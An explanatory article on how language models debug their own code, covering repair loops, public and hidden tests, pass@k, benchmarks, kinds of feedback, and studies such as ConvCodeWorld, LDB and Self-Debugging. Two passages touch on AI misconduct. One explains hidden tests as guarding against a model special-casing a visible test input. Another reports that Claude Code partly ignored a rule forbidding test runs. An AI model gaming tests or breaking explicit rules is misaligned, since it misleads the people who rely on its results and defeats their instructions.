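# How language models debug and refine their own code: kinds of feedback, zero-shot prompting and the limits of small models

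## How a model generates, tests and repairs its own code

In self-repair, a large language model revises a program that it wrote. A large language model is a neural network that generates text, including source code, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Its first attempt at a program often contains a mistake. A self-repair system keeps the faulty program, identifies what went wrong, usually by running it, and prompts the model for a corrected version. Researchers also call this self-debugging, self-refinement or self-correction.

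The procedure resembles ordinary debugging, and commercial coding tools now use it routinely. It is less clear how much it helps. That depends on how much useful information the feedback contains and how often a fresh attempt would have worked just as well.

### The repair loop

Suppose the task is to write a Python function, `second_largest(xs)`, that returns the second largest distinct value in a list of numbers. A model writes this line as the body of the function:

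`return sorted(xs)[-2]`

The line sorts the list in ascending order and takes the second item from the end. On [1,2,3] it returns 2, which is right. On [5,5,3] the sorted list is [3,5,5], so the function returns 5, but the correct answer is 3. The line takes no account of the word "distinct". Once a test has exposed the error, the model can write this instead:

`return sorted(set(xs))[-2]`

Here `set(xs)` discards duplicates, the sorted list becomes [3,5], and the function returns 3.

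*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) divides the process into four stages: code generation, code execution, feedback generation and code repair. The following example adds a specification at the start and a stopping rule at the end.

| Step | Who does it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | A person, or a benchmark | "Return the second largest distinct value" |
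| First program | The model | `sorted(xs)[-2]` |
| Test run | The computer | On [5,5,3] the program returns 5; the test expects 3 |
| Feedback | The computer, the model or both | The failed test, perhaps with a note that duplicates stay in the list |
| Revised program | The model | `sorted(set(xs))[-2]` |
| Stopping rule | Usually the computer | Every test passes, so the loop ends |

The prompt for the first program contains only the specification. The prompt for feedback adds the program and the error message, and the prompt for the repair adds the feedback. One cycle of feedback and revision is called a repair round.

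Designs differ most at the feedback step. A message such as "returned 5, expected 3" describes a symptom but not its cause, so Olausson and colleagues have a model write a short explanation of the failure before any model attempts a fix. A second model can write the explanation, or one model can produce both the explanation and the new program in a single response. In *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models*, Pan, Saxon and colleagues (2023) use a more general scheme in which a language model produces an output, a critic analyses it, and a refiner changes it. They distinguish feedback that the model generates about its own work from external feedback, such as that from another model or a tool. External feedback is convenient for code because a compiler or interpreter supplies it with almost no effort.

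The computer runs the program because a model's guess about what it would do is less reliable. In *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) asked models of up to 137 billion parameters to predict a program's output on a given input, and even the largest generally failed. Models have improved a great deal since then, but running the program still shows what it actually does on that input. Running it is also risky, because nobody has vetted the code. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) ran generated programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps a harmful program away from the host machine and the network.

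Olausson and colleagues simply stop when a program passes all the tests. Without tests, the loop needs another stopping rule. In the Self-Debugging method from *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023), the loop ends when the feedback indicates that the program is correct or after a maximum number of rounds. A maximum is needed in any case, because a model may never find the bug.

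### Public and hidden tests

A loop that stops when the tests pass can leave bugs that the tests don't catch. If the only test for `second_largest` had been [1,2,3], the first program would have passed and the loop would have ended without fixing the bug.

Researchers therefore often divide the tests into public ones, which the model may use as feedback during repair, and hidden ones, which are used only to grade the final program. The arrangement comes from programming competitions. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) explains that competitors see a few example inputs and outputs with each problem, debug against those, and then submit to a server that runs a much larger hidden set. Hiding the grading tests also keeps a model from writing code that passes only those tests. If the model were shown the test on [5,5,3], for example, it could add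 a line that returns 3 for exactly that list without solving the problem.

Passing the public tests is difficult, but it is far from proof that a program is correct. The AlphaCode system generated up to a million programs per problem and discarded about 99% of them for failing these tests. Tens of thousands could still remain for a single problem, and the system could submit only ten.

Some studies use the same tests for feedback and grading. Olausson and colleagues give the repair loop the full set of tests that decides success, so their results measure how well a model can satisfy tests it has access to, which is a more generous standard than hidden tests. The benchmark itself can also cause the overlap. *PaT*, a 2026 paper on code generation, notes that the original prompts of MBPP, a benchmark described below, contain the grading tests. It calls this label leakage and says it favours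 methods that select or refine programs. Chen, Lin and colleagues avoided the problem by showing the model one of each task's three tests and hiding the other two.

### Prompting and decoding

The model's parameters stay fixed throughout the loop, and all the information arrives through the prompt. Zero-shot prompting gives the model only an instruction. Few-shot prompting puts several worked examples before the task. For repair, each example would be a faulty program from another task, its error message and the corrected version. Olausson and colleagues used a single example, which is called one-shot prompting. An example shows the model the expected format and what a successful repair looks like, so a zero-shot result is a better measure of what a model can do without such help.

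The programs a model generates also depend on how the system picks each token. At every position, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, which depend on a setting called temperature. The system divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at temperature 1, they have probabilities of about 94% and 6% at temperature 0.5, and about 67% and 33% at temperature 2. Programs sampled at higher temperatures therefore vary more. Papers write greedy decoding as temperature 0.

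In principle, greedy decoding returns the same program every time for the same prompt, so a second attempt can help only if the prompt changes, as it does in a repair round. With sampling, a second attempt can differ without any feedback, and experimenters have to account for that before crediting an improvement to repair. The best sampling temperature depends on how many attempts the model gets. For a model with 679 million parameters, Chen, Tworek and colleagues found that 0.2 was best for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred.

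### Scoring with pass@k

The usual score is pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled programs passes all the grading tests. The obvious way to measure it is to draw *k* programs for each problem and count the problems with at least one success, but the result varies a lot from run to run. Chen, Tworek and colleagues instead draw a larger number of programs, *n*, count the *c* that pass, and calculate

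pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* programs out of *n*. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures.

Suppose a model writes ten programs for a problem and three pass, so n = 10 and c = 3. For k = 2, there are C(10, 2) = 45 pairs of programs. The seven failed programs form C(7, 2) = 21 pairs in which both are wrong, so the estimate is 1 − 21/45, or 0.533. For k = 1, the formula gives the plain success rate, 3/10. Using that rate to compute 1 − (1 − 0.3)² for k = 2 gives 0.51, but this method is biased and gives estimates that are too low on average. A benchmark's score is the mean of the estimates over all its problems.

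A high pass@k does not mean that a user would get a working program, because someone still has to pick a correct one from the *k* samples. In the same study, a version of OpenAI's Codex model solved 37.7% of problems with one sample each, and 77.5% when a problem counted as solved if any of 100 samples was correct. When the researchers selected the sample with the highest average token probability from the 100, without running the tests, the model solved 44.5%. Tests close part of that gap, and repair can too, but each revised program is another sample from the model. Olausson and colleagues count it as one, adding up every program in what they call a repair tree.

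### The benchmarks

A coding benchmark is a set of problems with tests attached. A handful of them supply much of the evidence on self-repair.

- HumanEval, from Chen, Tworek and colleagues, has 164 hand-written Python problems, each with a function's name and inputs, a short description and 7.7 tests on average.
- MBPP, short for Mostly Basic Programming Problems, is a set of 974 short Python tasks for entry-level programmers. Austin and colleagues collected it from crdworkers, who supplied three tests per task.
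- HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are stricter versions from a project called EvalPlus. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, raised HumanEval's average from 9.6 tests per problem, by their count, to 764, and EvalPlus' *Benchmarks* page gives a 35-fold increase for MBPP.
- APPS contains 10,000 problems from coding websites at introductory, interview and competition level. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, set half of them aside for testing, with 21.2 tests per problem on average.
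- CodeContests, which Li and colleagues released with AlphaCode, has 165 competition problems in its test set. Each comes with about 1.7 public example tests, 9.4 hidden tests and 193 further tests that a program generated by altering existing inputs.
- BigCodeBench moves closer to everyday programming: *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) describes 1,140 tasks that call on popular Python libraries. There are 139 of these libraries, and a task involves 2.8 of them on average, according to *Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI* (2026).

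Too few tests let wrong programs pass. Liu and colleagues give the example of a HumanEval problem in which the program must return the common elements of two lists in sorted order. ChatGPT's solution sorted the elements and then converted the result to a set, which loses the order. The program passed all the original tests but failed the extended ones. Across 26 models, the added tests lowered pass@k by up to 19.3–28.9%, depending on *k*, and changed the ranking of some models.

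Estimates of how often incorrect programs pass the tests differ widely. Li and colleagues manually checked 50 problems in each dataset that one of their models had "solved", and judged 30% of the accepted programs to be wrong for HumanEval, 60% for APPS and 4% for CodeContests. Hendrycks and colleagues had put the false positive rate below 1% for APPS problems with only two or three tests, largely because they divided by nearly all the problems of that kind, most of which their model failed outright. Of the 12 programs that passed a two-test problem, 8 were wrong. The error rate among accepted programs is the relevant one for a repair loop, because the loop ends when a program is accepted. However, the figures from Li and colleagues are probably somewhat high for ordinary use, because their model had between 200 and a million attempts at each problem, and that many attempts make it more likely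 that a wrong program will pass a weak set of tests.

HumanEval and MBPP are also old and, for current models, easy. The review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) treats even HumanEval+ and MBPP+ as "legacy anchors", useful only for comparison with earlier work. A model that solves 95% of HumanEval at the first attempt leaves about eight problems to repair, too few to show which kind of feedback works better. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that 96.3% of HumanEval's problems had leaked to one recent base model, ERNIE-5.5-Flash, and 73.8% to another, MiMo-V2.5, but only 9.1% to DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A model that has seen a problem may be recalling the solution when it appears to debug.

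### From trained repair models to coding agents

Automatic program repair began before language models were prompted to fix their own code. Researchers first built statistical and learned systems mainly to fix code written by people, and around 2020 some began to apply repair models to machine-generated programs as a finishing step. These systems needed separate training. In 2021, Austin and colleagues showed that a general language model could revise its code in conversation with a person who gave it hints. Its success rate on a set of tasks rose from 30% to 65% over four turns. In 2023, several groups prompted models to revise their work using automatic feedback, without human hints or extra training. Self-Debugging did this for code, while Self-Refine and Reflexion did it more broadly. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey by Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), traces the standard cycle of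 generating, critiquing and revising to Self-Refine and Reflexion, and describes this bounded kind of refinement as "already industrial practice".

Coding agents now run the loop routinely. An agent is a language model inside a program that lets it use tools, such as a file editor or a command line. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how OpenAI's agent works. The model requests a command, the surrounding program runs it and appends the output to the prompt, and the model responds to the longer prompt. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists a typical sequence for the instruction "fix the failing tests", in which the model runs the tests, reads the error output, finds and reads the relevant files, edits them, and runs the tests again.

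The computer still runs the code, but the model now makes decisions that an experimenter's script makes in the research version. It chooses which tests to run and when, and it decides when to stop. Codex's loop ends when the model sends the user a message instead of requesting another command. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, Claude stops when it judges the task complete or needs more context.

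## What compilers, tests and execution traces tell the model

A compiler can reject a faulty program, a test can fail on it, a debugger can record what its variables held, and an expert can explain the mistake. In *CONVCODEWORLD*, Han, Hwang and colleagues (2025) judge such feedback by whether it locates the fault and whether it gives guidance on the fix. The table applies both criteria to the faulty `second_largest`, whose body was `return sorted(xs)[-2]`. The row on variables splits that line into `ordered = sorted(xs)` and `return ordered[-2]` so that there is an intermediate value to show.

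| Feedback | Message for `second_largest` | Locates the fault? | Suggests a fix? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler | None, because the code is valid Python | No | No |
| Static analysis | "Missing function or method docstring" | No | No |
| Bare verdict | "The code is wrong. Please fix it." | No | No |
| Failed test | On [5,5,3], expected 3, got 5 | Gives the input but not the line | No |
| Variable values | `xs` is [5,5,3]; `ordered` is [3,5,5]; the function returns 5 | Yes, if the model notices the repeated 5 | No |
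| Expert advice | "The list still contains duplicates when you take the second item. Remove them before sorting." | Yes | Yes |

Han and colleagues rate tests more highly than the table does. They say a complete set of tests locates faults precisely. A crash provides more information than a wrong answer. Given the input [5], the same function stops with "IndexError: list index out of range", and the traceback, the report Python prints after a crash, includes the line number.

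### Nine combinations of feedback

ConvCodeWorld, a test environment built by Han and colleagues, measures how much these differences matter. A model writes a program and then has up to ten rounds to repair it, with the same combination of feedback each time. Every combination includes compiler messages. The researchers vary the test results (none, the first three tests or all tests) and the verbal advice (none, novice or expert), which makes nine combinations. They ran 21 models, three from OpenAI and 18 open ones with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on the 1,140 problems of BigCodeBench, which have an average of 5.6 tests each.

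OpenAI's GPT-4o writes the verbal advice. When playing a novice, it puts the compiler and test output into words, sometimes with a guess at the cause. When playing an expert, it compares the faulty program with the benchmark's reference solution and describes what to change. The simulated expert therefore has the correct answer to work from, which compilers and tests never have and human reviewers often lack.

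The benchmark has two scores. Recall is the share of problems that the model solves by the last round. Mean reciprocal rank also depends on how many programs the model needs to solve each problem. A problem scores 1/*k* if the *k*th program is the first correct one, or 0 if no program is correct, and the final score is the average over all problems. A model that solves one problem with its first program, another with its fourth and a third not at all has a recall of 2/3 and a mean reciprocal rank of (1 + 1/4 + 0)/3, or about 0.42.

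These are the recall scores, in percent, for four of the models:

| Feedback | GPT-4 | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | CodeLlama-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first program only) | 46.0 | 45.4 | 31.4 | 21.8 |
| Compiler | 46.0 | 45.4 | 31.8 | 21.8 |
| Compiler, some tests | 60.3 | 56.2 | 38.4 | 22.9 |
| Compiler, all tests | 70.5 | 64.8 | 40.0 | 23.0 |
| Compiler, novice | 46.0 | 45.4 | 31.7 | 21.8 |
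| Compiler, some tests, novice | 61.9 | 59.5 | 43.2 | 26.2 |
| Compiler, all tests, novice | 72.5 | 70.8 | 51.8 | 30.5 |
| Compiler, expert | 89.7 | 86.7 | 80.9 | 61.7 |
| Compiler, some tests, expert | 91.1 | 88.9 | 80.2 | 53.9 |
| Compiler, all tests, expert | 92.5 | 91.8 | 83.7 | 55.2 |

A smaller table in the paper lists 55.2% for CodeLlama-7B and 92.5% for GPT-4 with compiler messages and expert advice. In the full results, those figures are for the setting that also includes all the tests. Without the tests, the two models reached 61.7% and 89.7%.

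Models can rank differently on the two scores. With every kind of help, GPT-4o had a slightly higher mean reciprocal rank than GPT-4 (65.3 against 64.8) but a lower recall (86.2% against 92.5%). GPT-4o got more programs right on the first attempt, while GPT-4 repaired more of its failures.

### Compiler and static-analysis messages

Compiler messages alone made almost no difference in ConvCodeWorld because the compiler found almost no errors. All of CodeLlama-7B's first programs compiled. Python checks little more than syntax before it runs a program, and models rarely make syntax errors.

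A Java compiler also checks types and looks up every name, so it catches more. *LLMLOOP* (Ravi, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect with a tool that sends a model's Java code through a series of feedback loops. The tool ran GPT-4o-mini ten times on each of the 164 problems in HumanEval-X, a multilingual version of HumanEval. The first programs passed the hidden tests 71.65% of the time. Fixing compilation errors raised this to 76.40%, and feedback from the example tests raised it to 79.51%. The next loop used PMD, a static analyser that looks for flaws such as unused variables and empty error handlers, and raised the rate to 79.57%. Further loops with automatically generated tests raised it to 80.85%.

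LLMLOOP reaches a pass@10 of 90.24%, against 76.22% for the model without any loops, but much of that gap may not come from the feedback. By default, the tool starts at temperature 0 and raises the temperature by 0.1 whenever an error persists. The ten baseline programs for a problem were therefore probably nearly identical, while the loops produced more varied programs. The baseline also called the model only once per run. Ten samples without loops at a higher temperature would have been a fairer comparison.

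Static analysis can even make repair worse. In *FeedbackEval*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five large models one chance to repair a faulty Python program for each of 572 tasks. The tasks came from HumanEval, from CoderEval, which draws on real projects, and from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real GitHub issues. The SWE-bench faults were real. For the other tasks, the researchers altered correct solutions or collected wrong answers from GPT-4o-mini, so the models were mostly repairing code they hadn't written. Every repair prompt described what the function should do.

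The models repaired an average of 49.2% of the programs when given warnings from pylint, a static analyser for Python, and 53.1% when told only that the code was wrong. One example suggests why. A function call had too many arguments, and pylint warned about unused ones. The model tidied up part of the code but left the faulty call in place.

### Bare verdicts and failed tests

Telling the model only that the code is wrong gives it no information about the error, but it does prompt the model to check the code again. This worked surprisingly well in FeedbackEval, where the repair rate was 53.1%, compared with 57.9% when the model received real test output with failing inputs and expected results. The model could often find the mistake by comparing the code with the task description. That is probably easiest when the faulty program is a correct one with a single operator changed.

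*Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues, 2026) repeated part of the experiment on an earlier, 394-task version of the benchmark and found the same ranking for Python. GPT-4o repaired 60.4% of the programs with test output, 57.5% with the bare verdict and 54.1% with pylint's warnings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did best with test output and worst with pylint's warnings.

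The researchers then tried Java, where test output had no detectable advantage. GPT-4o-mini repaired 43 of 50 logic errors after a bare verdict and 41 of 50 after seeing the output of JUnit, Java's standard testing framework. The faults may have been too easy, since GPT-4o-mini had introduced them itself. Another possible explanation is that the tests checked whether a condition was true, without a custom message. For `second_largest`, such a test would report that the check on [5,5,3] had failed, but not that the function had returned 5. Python's pytest prints the value. "Test feedback" can therefore be little more than a bare verdict, depending on how the tests are written.

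Small models may gain little from test output, even when it is detailed. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) compared test output with placebo feedback, a notice that the program was wrong with no details. For models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, the real output was better by 0.0, 2.6 and 0.8 points, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

ConvCodeWorld shows a similar pattern. Going from three tests to all of them raised GPT-4's recall by 10 points, but CodeLlama-7B's by only 0.1. The full set of tests is also used to grade the program, so GPT-4's gain partly reflects seeing requirements it would otherwise have had to infer. The weaker models made better use of the same results when the simulated novice restated them in words. With all tests available, this raised Llama-3.1-8B from 40.0% to 51.8%, while GPT-4 gained only two points. The novice hadn't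 seen the solution, so at least part of the smaller model's difficulty was in interpreting raw output.

A message can also combine a test result with an instruction. Zhang and Kothari (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, wrote a template for each way a program can fail on LeetCode, a website of programming problems. After a wrong answer, the model receives the test case with the expected and actual output. After a crash or compilation error, it receives the error message. If the program is too slow, the model receives a message saying so, with the instruction "Optimize the time complexity of your algorithm." They tested four models for up to ten rounds on 32 problems that the models had often failed. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, made much better use of the feedback than the others. Syntax errors and crashes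 were much easier to repair than faults in the logic or algorithm.

In a separate experiment on 200 problems, Zhang and Kothari put the sentence about time complexity in the original prompt. All four models then produced fewer Java programs that ran out of time. For this kind of failure, at least part of the benefit comes from advice a user could give without running the code.

### Variable values and smaller functions

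A failed test shows that something went wrong between the input and the output. Programmers usually narrow this down by pausing the program and looking at its variables. Zhong, Wang and Shang (2024), in *Debug like a Human*, automated the practice in a system called LDB:

1. LDB runs the program on a public test that it fails.
2. It divides the execution into basic blocks, which are stretches of code with no branches into or out of the middle.
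3. It records the value of each variable before and after every block. If a loop makes the record too long for the prompt, it keeps only a sample of the blocks.
4. The model receives the task description and these values, and judges for each block whether it is correct, with an explanation.
5. The model rewrites the program using those judgements, and the cycle repeats until the public tests pass or ten rounds are over.

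The two-line version of `second_largest` has no branches, so it is a single block. LDB would show [5,5,3] before the block and [3,5,5] after it. If the function found its answer with a loop and an `if` statement, LDB would record each pass through the loop separately, and the model could see at which number the answer went wrong.

With GPT-3.5, LDB raised accuracy on HumanEval from 73.8% to 82.9%. Self-Debugging, in which the model explains or traces its code without seeing the real values, reached 81.1%. The recorded values therefore added 1.8 points on HumanEval, or about three problems out of 164, and 1.6 points on MBPP. StarCoder, a weaker model with 15 billion parameters, barely improved on HumanEval with either method. These are old models, but the result suggests that most of the gain came from steps the methods share, such as going through the code piece by piece and trying again.

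*From Code to Correctness* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes MGDebugger, a system that relies more heavily on dividing up the program. A model first rewrites the faulty program as a tree of small functions, where the main function calls helpers that may call helpers of their own. The model then works out test cases for each function from the public tests of the whole program. The system runs these tests from the lowest functions up and asks the model to repair any function that fails before moving to the next level.

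During a repair, the model acts as a Python interpreter instead of receiving recorded values. It goes through the function line by line and writes down how each variable changes. Shi and colleagues chose this because some code is difficult to run and complete traces contain a lot of irrelevant detail. The simulated values can be wrong, and so can the expected results the model works out for the helper functions. Short functions probably reduce both kinds of error because there is less to simulate.

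MGDebugger raised accuracy on HumanEval by as much as 18.9 points, from 75.6% to 94.5%, using open models with 7 to 22 billion parameters. Dividing the program into functions mattered most. Without that step, the share of faulty programs that the system repaired fell from 76.3% to 52.6%. The difference may not come from better debugging, though, because the model has to write the program out again to divide it and may correct the mistake as it does so.

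### Advice from an expert who has seen the solution

In ConvCodeWorld, expert advice improved results far more than any other kind of feedback. With compiler messages and expert advice, CodeLlama-7B solved 61.7% of the problems, more than GPT-4 solved on its first attempts. However, the expert works from the reference solution, so its advice may simply give the solution away.

Han and colleagues checked in two ways whether the expert was copying the reference solution into its advice. They searched the advice for "ground truth code", the label for that solution in the expert's instructions. The phrase appeared in 2.5% of GPT-4o's messages, compared with 51.1% of GPT-4's when GPT-4 played the expert. They also gave the reference solution directly to the models. GPT-4 then solved 97.9% of the problems after one round, compared with 70.0% with expert advice. GPT-4o evidently wasn't copying out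 the code, but a plain description of the correct algorithm would pass both checks and could give away most of the answer.

FeedbackEval gives a better estimate of how much access to the solution improves advice, because GPT-4o-mini wrote advice both with and without it. The models repaired 62.9% of the programs when the advice was written with the solution and 48.8% when it was written without. The bare verdict did better than the uninformed advice, with 53.1% repaired. In the example with too many arguments, the uninformed advice led the model to add error handling and leave the faulty call unchanged. Advice can sound specific even when it misses the fault, and the model may follow it.

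Human advice probably falls somewhere between these two conditions. Han and colleagues had two people rate messages from their simulated expert and messages that real users had sent to ChatGPT. The raters found 55% of the simulated messages helpful and 35% of the real ones. The ConvCodeWorld results with expert advice are best read as an upper estimate of what a model could do with a very well-informed reviewer.

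Adding other feedback to good advice doesn't always help. GPT-4 improved from 89.7% to 92.5% when it received all the test results along with the advice, but CodeLlama-7B fell from 61.7% to 55.2%, and Qwen1.5-32B from 75.9% to 57.1%. Han and colleagues suspect that weaker models lose track when a prompt contains several kinds of feedback. The larger models in FeedbackEval did about as well with expert advice alone (62.9%) as with a mixture of expert advice, test output, pylint's warnings and the bare verdict (63.6%). On the real GitHub issues, advice alone worked slightly better.

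Generating the advice takes time and money, up to $215 for CodeLlama-7B, which needed the most advice. Han and colleagues therefore also released ConvCodeBench, a static version that reuses saved conversations. In each round, the model being tested receives a program that CodeLlama-7B wrote in the original experiment, together with the saved feedback, and tries to correct it. Its answer doesn't affect the next round, so all the rounds can run at once. The rankings are close to those of the live version, with rank correlations between 0.82 and 0.99, where 1 means an identical order.

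The researchers chose a weak model's conversations because they leave plenty to repair. When they used GPT-4's instead, with all tests and expert advice, CodeLlama-7B had a recall of 93.6% and Llama-3.1-70B had 94.6%, which hardly distinguishes them. Reusing the weak model's conversations means that every model except CodeLlama-7B corrects another model's program, so ConvCodeBench tests repair in general more than self-repair.

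### Context that the tests leave out

In a larger project, a test may specify exactly what the code must do and still leave out information the model needs to write it. In *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took methods from Java projects on GitHub, removed the code that raises an exception (Java's way of signalling an error), and asked models to restore it from the tests. In one example, a test starts a fax service twice and checks for a `FaxException`. The test doesn't show how to construct a `FaxException` or that the class has a variable, `initialized`, which records whether the service has already started, and the model needs both facts to restore the code.

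Their system, EXCODER, collects such facts by analysing the project and running the tests. It adds these to the prompt:

- how to construct the required exception
- the variables and methods that the code can use
- the lines that each test reaches
- any exceptions that already occur along the way
- the tests of the method's normal behaviour

On 304 methods, this raised pass@1 for Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B from 73.36% to 85.92%, and for GPT-5 Mini from 82.73% to 95.03%. Extra attempts didn't make up for the missing context, since GPT-5 Mini's pass@10 with only the method and the tests was 91.45%, below its pass@1 with EXCODER's prompt. The experiment had no repair rounds, but a repair loop that returned only failed tests would lack the same context. A coding agent can find some of it by opening the relevant files.

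### Coding agents that cannot run code

Agents usually run tests many times while they work. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) counted an average of 8.8 test runs per task in 7,745 public records of agents working on SWE-bench, the collection of GitHub issues from which SWE-bench Verified comes. They also had three agents work on the same 200 issues under several rules, from no execution to unlimited execution. In the strictest condition, the prompt prohibited running tests or project scripts, and the projects' dependencies were missing. The agents could still read, search and edit files.

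| Agent and model | Issues | Resolved without execution | Resolved with unlimited execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-bench Lite | 63% | 64% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-bench Verified | 64% | 67% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | SWE-bench Lite | 74% | 73% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | SWE-bench Verified | 73% | 75% |
| OpenCode, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | SWE-bench Lite | 7% | 6% |
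| OpenCode, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | SWE-bench Verified | 13% | 14% |

Claude Code and Codex lost 1.25 percentage points on average. Claude Code used less than half as many tokens and took about half the time, but Codex saved little.

Claude Code didn't fully follow the rule. It tried to run tests about 0.8 times per issue, and roughly half of those attempts produced a usable result. When Lin and colleagues blocked the commands outright, Claude Code resolved 63% of the Verified issues, four points fewer than with unlimited execution. None of the differences was statistically significant, but each row of the table covers only 100 issues. In five of the six comparisons, the study was too small to rule out a true difference of five points or more, so execution may still have a modest benefit.

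Lin and colleagues investigated why running code had helped so little. Even without running code, Claude Code and Codex edited the right file more than 95% of the time, and in more than half of all cases they made a single edit and never changed it. Between 81% and 100% of the failed patches had passed the tests that the agent chose to run, so those tests rarely exposed the failure. The models may also have seen some of these public projects in training. Word-for-word recall is unlikely to be the main explanation, because only 24% of Claude Code's patches and 1% of Codex's were identical with and without execution, but a model could still remember roughly where a fix belongs.

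Test output sometimes hindered OpenCode, which runs a much weaker model. It did best with a budget of one test run, resolving 14% of the Lite issues and 17% of the Verified ones. With unlimited runs, the output filled its limited context, and it often finished without producing a patch.

Judging by these results, a capable agent gains little from tests it selects for itself, at least while it is working on a well-described bug. Tests can help more when they give the model new information. In ConvCodeWorld, where the failures came from the same tests that graded the program, GPT-4's recall rose from 46.0% to 70.5%. An agent working on a GitHub issue can't see the hidden tests. If it has misunderstood the issue, it is likely to write tests with the same misunderstanding, and its patch will pass them.

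## When the model explains and criticises its own code

A model can also write its own feedback. It reads the program it has produced, explains what the code does or looks for mistakes, and then revises the program. This needs no tests and uses only some extra tokens. However, a model that overlooked the word "distinct" while writing `second_largest` may overlook it again while reviewing the code.

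### Self-Debugging

Chen and colleagues based Self-Debugging on "rubber duck debugging", in which a programmer explains code line by line to a rubber duck and often notices the mistake on the way. A full round has three steps:

1. Generation: the model writes a program.
2. Explanation: the model describes the program in words, or works through what it would do on an example input.
3. Feedback: the model or a set of tests decides whether the program is correct. If it is wrong, the verdict and any explanation go into the prompt for the next program.

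The researchers allowed up to ten rounds, although most successful repairs took no more than three. They compared four kinds of feedback. For `second_largest`, these would look roughly like this:

| Format | Feedback |
|---|---|
| Simple | "The code above is wrong. Please fix it." |
| Unit test | The verdict, with the failed test: on [5,5,3], expected 3, got 5 |
| Explanation | "The function sorts the list and returns the second item from the end." |
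| Trace | "`xs` is [5,5,3]. Sorting gives [3,5,5]. The second item from the end is 5." |

The model predicts the trace without running the code, whereas LDB provides values recorded during execution. The prompts were also few-shot, with examples of explanations, verdicts and repairs, so the results don't measure zero-shot ability.

The method was tested on three benchmarks with different amounts of outside help. In Spider, the model writes a SQL database query and has no tests, but it sees the table that the query returns. In TransCoder, it translates 560 C++ functions into Python, and the prompt includes all ten tests for each function. In MBPP, it sees one of three tests. Accuracies are in percent, and Codex refers to OpenAI's early code model, not its current agent.

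| Benchmark and feedback | Codex | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | StarCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider, no debugging | 81.3 | 71.1 | 73.2 | 64.7 |
| Spider, simple | 81.3 | 72.2 | 73.4 | 64.9 |
| Spider, explanation | 84.1 | 72.2 | 73.6 | 64.9 |
| TransCoder, no debugging | 80.4 | 89.1 | 77.3 | 70.0 |
| TransCoder, simple | 89.3 | 91.6 | 80.9 | 72.9 |
| TransCoder, unit test | 91.6 | 92.7 | 88.8 | 76.4 |
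| TransCoder, unit test and explanation | 92.5 | 92.7 | 90.4 | 76.6 |
| TransCoder, unit test and trace | 87.9 | 92.3 | 89.5 | 73.6 |
| MBPP, no debugging | 61.4 | 67.6 | 72.8 | 47.2 |
| MBPP, simple | 68.2 | 70.8 | 78.8 | 50.6 |
| MBPP, unit test | 69.4 | 72.2 | 80.6 | 52.2 |
| MBPP, unit test and explanation | 69.8 | 74.2 | 80.4 | 52.2 |
| MBPP, unit test and trace | 70.8 | 72.8 | 80.2 | 53.2 |

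The paper's abstract reports improvements of up to 12% with tests and 2–3% on Spider with explanations. The larger figure matches Codex's result on TransCoder, which rose from 80.4% to 92.5%. Simple feedback produced most of that gain, 8.9 points, though tests still determined which programs went back for repair. Once the model had the failed test, its own explanation added two points at most, and its imagined traces lowered three of the four TransCoder scores.

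The smaller figure applies only to Codex, which gained 2.8 points on Spider overall and about nine on the hardest queries. Explanations raised GPT-4's score by 0.4 points and StarCoder's by 0.2. Chen and colleagues suspect that GPT-4, which OpenAI had tuned to follow plain instructions, made less use of the worked examples.

Even on Spider, the model had execution results to work from as well as its own explanation. One of the paper's examples asks which customers have both "On Road" and "Shipped" as an order status. The first query selected customers with either status, and the model rejected it after explaining the query and comparing it with the question. The second query looked for a single order with both statuses, which is impossible, so it returned an empty table. That gave the model real execution feedback. The model then wrote a query that found the customers with each status separately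 and kept those on both lists.

In a further experiment on TransCoder and MBPP, the models had no test results and had to judge their own programs. On MBPP, Codex's accuracy fell from 61.4% to 57.6% when it gave only a verdict, but rose to 64.4% with explanations and 66.2% with imagined execution traces. GPT-4 rose from 72.8% to about 76% with any of these formats, and GPT-3.5 gained less than two points. On TransCoder, Codex gained up to 3.5 points, GPT-4 about one and GPT-3.5 none. Without test results, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to be overconfident in their first programs.

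### Self-Refine

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses no tests. A single model writes an answer, criticises it and revises it, with a different kind of prompt for each step. Each revision prompt contains all the earlier versions and critiques, so that the model can avoid repeating a mistake. The loop ends after four rounds, or earlier if the critique indicates that the answer needs no more work.

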